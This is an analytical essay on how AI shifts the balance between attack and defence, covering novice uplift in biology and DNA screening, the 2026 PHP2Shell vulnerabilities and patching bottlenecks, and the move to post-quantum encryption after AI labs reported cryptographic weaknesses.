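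AI helps far more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks where a comparison was possible. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that working scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, nevertheless warn against relying on people's inexperience for protection, because they think the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills.

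The trial cannot show whether screening works, because the researchers supplied the DNA. An attacker needs both skill and DNA, so a shortage of one does not make the other unimportant. Suppose 5 percent of would-be attackers could build a weapon if they had the DNA, and screening denies it to nine in ten of them. Among a hundred attackers, screening would prevent 4.5 successes. If better AI raised the 5 percent to 20, the same screening would prevent 18. This assumes that skilled attackers are no better than others at evading screening, which is generous to screening because some of them could make the DNA with a machine in their own laboratory.

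Screening becomes more valuable as AI makes laboratory work easier, if attackers cannot easily get DNA elsewhere. That is a reason to close the gaps in screening while a lack of skill still stops most novices. Benchtop machines sold without screening before October 2027 may be in use for years afterwards.

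## Software patching and the replacement of encryption

A DNA company can refuse a suspicious order, but a hacker who has found a flaw in a website's software may not need anything from a supplier. Knowing about the flaw is equally useful to attackers and defenders, but defenders also need to write a fix, test that it breaks nothing else, and install it on every machine that runs the software. Testers, update systems and the staff who run them are of little use to attackers, so they are complements specific to defence.

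Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems that find software flaws could help both attackers and defenders. A key question for them is whether defenders can use such systems before harmful uses spread. Once AI has made flaws easy for everyone to find, the answer depends mostly on how fast defenders can repair the ones they find.

### Which step is worth speeding

Suppose attackers and defenders start examining the same program on day 0. Without AI, defenders find a flaw on day 30, take 60 days to write and test a fix, and need another 40 days to install it on a typical server. Attackers would not have an attack ready until day 200 without seeing the fix, but once it is published, they can use it to locate the flaw and build an attack in 10 days.

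AI then cuts the defenders' search to 2 days. Attackers working alone are ready on day 42, and they need only 2 days to build an attack from a published fix. Repair takes as long as before. The table shows this case and four attempts to improve on it.

| Case | Fix published | Fix installed | First attack | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Day 90 | Day 130 | Day 100 | 30 |
| AI speeds discovery for both sides | Day 62 | Day 102 | Day 42 | 60 |
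| Defenders also find the flaw at once | Day 60 | Day 100 | Day 42 | 58 |
| Writing the fix takes 30 days | Day 32 | Day 72 | Day 34 | 38 |
| Installation takes 20 days | Day 62 | Day 82 | Day 42 | 40 |
| Both repair steps take half as long | Day 32 | Day 52 | Day 34 | 18 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why repair becomes the bottleneck. Easier discovery doubles the server's exposure even though defenders learn of the flaw four weeks sooner. Finding the flaw even faster would save only two days, while halving the time either repair step takes would save at least twenty.

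Finishing fixes faster reduces exposure only up to a point. If the fix comes out before day 40, attackers learn of the flaw from the fix itself. The server would then be exposed for 38 days whether the fix took 10 days or 30, and only faster installation would shorten that period.

### The PHP emergency

About 70 percent of websites use PHP, a programming language that volunteers maintain with the help of a small non-profit, the PHP Foundation. In October 2026 they published emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a server.

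A developer had noticed signs of one of them in 2024, but nobody knew then how to turn it into an attack, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team drafted several repairs, but each risked causing other problems, such as breaking existing software. The team worked by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

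On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later it reported a way to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The fix became the foundation's top priority and came out 71 days later. Discovery mattered here mainly because proof of the danger gave the team a reason to settle on a repair.

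Software maintainers usually keep a serious flaw secret until they can publish a fix, which they share early with companies that distribute the software or run many servers. The PHP flaws stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned release. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their reference numbers began to circulate that afternoon, with an exaggerated severity score. Five hours later Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) reports that the security company watchTowr also publicly confirmed that the flaws were real.

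The PHP team moved the release to 21 October. It could not publish at once because distributors were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. One distributor, Chainguard, gave its customers the fix early. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports do not withstand scrutiny. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), the foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else waited for it. Chainguard's decision protected its own customers sooner but put users of other suppliers at greater risk.

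Kelly's *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that security agencies told operators to install the fix or take their systems offline. Companies and governments took down hundreds of sites. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs, according to Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had installed. An up-to-date list of the software on each machine would have saved much of that time.

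### What the attackers managed

Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Mass activity began soon after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed.

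Four days later there was proof that attacks could work. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful break-ins to decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy targets. Around the same time, the security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

More serious reports followed on 28 October. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported 25 compromised servers and attributed the attack to a suspected China-linked group that had used AI to help build it. At least one serious breach therefore occurred in late October, but the wave of break-ins that many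 people had expected did not.

In December Irei asked whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known breaches is weak evidence that it did, because nobody can tell how much of that is due to rapid patching and how much to the difficulty of the attack. Calif and another security firm, Trail of Bits, had working attacks that they kept private. On 21 October, operators could not know whether criminals had one too. For most of them, it was reasonable to go offline for a few hours to have time to install the fix.

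By 19 November, PHP had published fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Operators who had rushed to install the October version had to update again within a month. Better testing might have spared them this, so a programme that pays only for faster fixes could neglect testing.

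### Could volunteers handle the reports?

A week before the emergency, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) described the team's workload. Since 1 July the team had published 15 flaws and closed 106 other reports, about seven in eight of the total, because they were mistaken, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Ruling out a false report can take as long as confirming a real one, and the team still had a backlog. Whittaker notes that reports were increasing while the number of contributors stayed about the same.

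The team was handling about eight reports a week. If ten arrived each week, the queue would grow by about a hundred in a year. If AI doubled arrivals to twenty a week, the queue would grow by more than six hundred in a year, and a recruit who handled two a week would reduce that growth by only about a hundred. The team has therefore moved some of the work to senders by accepting AI-written reports only from people who have reproduced the problem and understand what they are sending.

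The PHP team also uses AI. Earlier in 2026 it had access to Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's leading model for security work, mostly through connections at Alpha-Omega, a group that supports open-source security. It later received access to Daybreak Red, an OpenAI system for approved defenders only. The team uses it to check whether a reported attack works and to group reports with the same cause. People still make every decision and write or review every fix.

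Money for staff probably mattered at least as much. The foundation set up a security team in May and added people in July and September. It says it could not have put several people on the October fix full-time without funding. It made this claim while asking for donations, but the history supports it, since the problem stayed unfixed for two years while few people had time for it and was fixed in ten weeks once they did. Volunteers alone probably could not have handled the reports of 2026.

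### Early access for defenders

Giving defenders a strong model early helps most if they can finish repairs before attackers get a similar one. In the AI case above, finding and fixing a flaw and installing the patch took 102 days, so a three-month head start would be 12 days too short. Defenders who search faster than they repair also build up a list of unfixed flaws, which would be very valuable to anyone who stole it. A company that offers a maintainer free access to a flaw-finding model should therefore also offer to pay for repairs.

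These tools are dual-use, since a system that checks whether an attack works can also help someone build one. The late-October breach shows that attackers already have capable AI. Restricting the strongest tools to approved defenders gives them some time, but it may exclude small projects that nobody has thought to approve. A model that writes fixes is also a general programming tool, which AI developers could use to speed up their own research. Test suites, software inventories and trained maintainers carry much less of this risk, so they are safer to fund.

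Fixes reveal the flaws they repair, and this problem is harder to solve. Maintainers can send a fix to the largest hosting companies before publishing it, but each company they tell might leak it. If each has a 1 percent chance of doing so, a group of 50 has a 61 percent chance of keeping the secret, and a group of 200 has only a 13 percent chance. Automatic updates reduce the problem by shortening the time between publication and installation. However, they also deliver a bad fix to everyone at once, which is another reason to fund testing.

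### Machines that nobody updates

The October fixes covered only recent versions of PHP. Of 5.1 million internet addresses that appeared to run PHP, at least 758,000 used a version too old for official updates, according to figures in Greig. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a fix. The analyst Adrian Sanabria says PHP also runs inside old routers, storage devices and office equipment, though these pose little risk if strangers cannot reach them over a network.

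Neglected machines can account for most of the exposure. Suppose a thousand servers have a flaw, and operators patch half of them after 40 days but never patch the other half, which stay in use for three years. The neglected servers account for 96 percent of the total time that servers are vulnerable. Halving the patching time for the rest would reduce that total by less than 2 percent, while replacing a tenth of the neglected servers would reduce it by nearly 10 percent.

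This count gives an abandoned hobby site the same weight as a bank, and banks are more likely to install updates. But attackers can use a hobby site to hide their tracks or attack somebody else. The practical options for machines that cannot be patched are to replace them, disconnect them or put a filter in front of them. A government could pay for this in places with old equipment and little money, such as small hospitals and water companies.

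### The balance between attack and defence

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks, but did not settle whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. The PHP case suggests that the answer differs between organisations. A large hosting company that gets fixes early and installs them automatically may become safer, while a small firm with an old server faces more capable attackers and has no new protection.

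In the long run, defenders have an advantage because they can find and remove flaws before they release software, so those flaws never expose anyone. Whether the total number of flaws falls depends on how quickly programmers add new ones. If they add 10 a month to a program and repair 5 percent of the existing ones each month, the number settles at about 200. Repairing 20 percent would bring it down to 50. But if AI also helped them write so much code that they added 30 a month, the number would settle at 150.

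Jones's asymmetry between slow benefits and quick harms applies most strongly during the transition, while thousands of programs still contain old flaws.

### Replacing encryption before it fails

A flaw in the mathematics of an encryption method can be much harder to fix than a programming mistake, because people may have to replace the method everywhere they use it. Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which nobody could yet build, would quickly solve the most important of these problems.

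In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers to propose methods that would resist quantum computers and to look for weaknesses in each other's proposals. It published the first post-quantum standards in August 2024. NIST started early because replacing encryption takes years, and a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption can be broken.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple rule. Let *x* be the number of years messages must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until somebody can break it. There is a problem if

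*x* + *y* > *z*

If messages must stay secret for ten years, replacing the encryption takes eight, and the old encryption is broken in fifteen, then three years' worth of messages will become readable too soon. If it is broken in five years instead, thirteen years' worth will become readable too soon, including five years of messages that people have already sent, which faster replacement cannot protect.

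The warning in December 2026 came from AI research. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that a new and valid discovery affected algorithms in use, but saw no immediate threat. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models.

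The companies had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies also brought forward their own switch to those standards, which is now due in the first half of 2027. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of online finance.

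This secrecy gives defenders a head start, as PHP's embargo did, but it may be harder to maintain. The two companies made their discoveries independently, so a third could do the same. Replacing encryption also takes years, so the secret would have to last much longer than PHP's did. However, a tested replacement already exists because NIST started its competition without waiting for proof of danger.

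### What earlier adoption would have cost and saved

In 2024 the White House estimated that moving civilian federal agencies to post-quantum encryption would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. Spending the money two years sooner, at 3 percent interest, would have added about $430 million. The extra cost would have been worthwhile if it gave a one in ten chance of avoiding a loss of more than $4.3 billion. It would actually have been somewhat higher, because agencies would have had to scrap equipment before it wore out.

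Only a small group can estimate the benefit of switching early, because the companies have not said which algorithms are weak. An agency that switched in 2024 has gained little so far if the weak algorithms are minor ones. But if they protect messages that must stay secret for decades, the agency has kept two years of those messages safe from anyone who can break the old algorithms, and it does not have to rush a replacement now.

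Adopting new encryption methods much earlier could have been a mistake. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, one of NIST's remaining candidates, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society vulnerable. The dilemma is less severe for encryption because a sender can use an old method and a new one together, so that a spy has to break both. This is somewhat slower and uses more bandwidth, but messages are no less secure than before if the new method turns out to be weak.

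The new standards may not last forever either. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some problems related to those that two of the standards rely on. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the standards but expected it to improve, and advised organisations to keep switching to them. NIST said it remained confident in the standards.

Old equipment is also a problem, since some cars, electricity meters and payment terminals have encryption built into parts that nobody can update remotely. An owner who replaces them with devices tied to one new algorithm may have to replace those too if someone finds a way to break it. Devices that can switch algorithms cost more to design and test, but their owners could respond with a software update.
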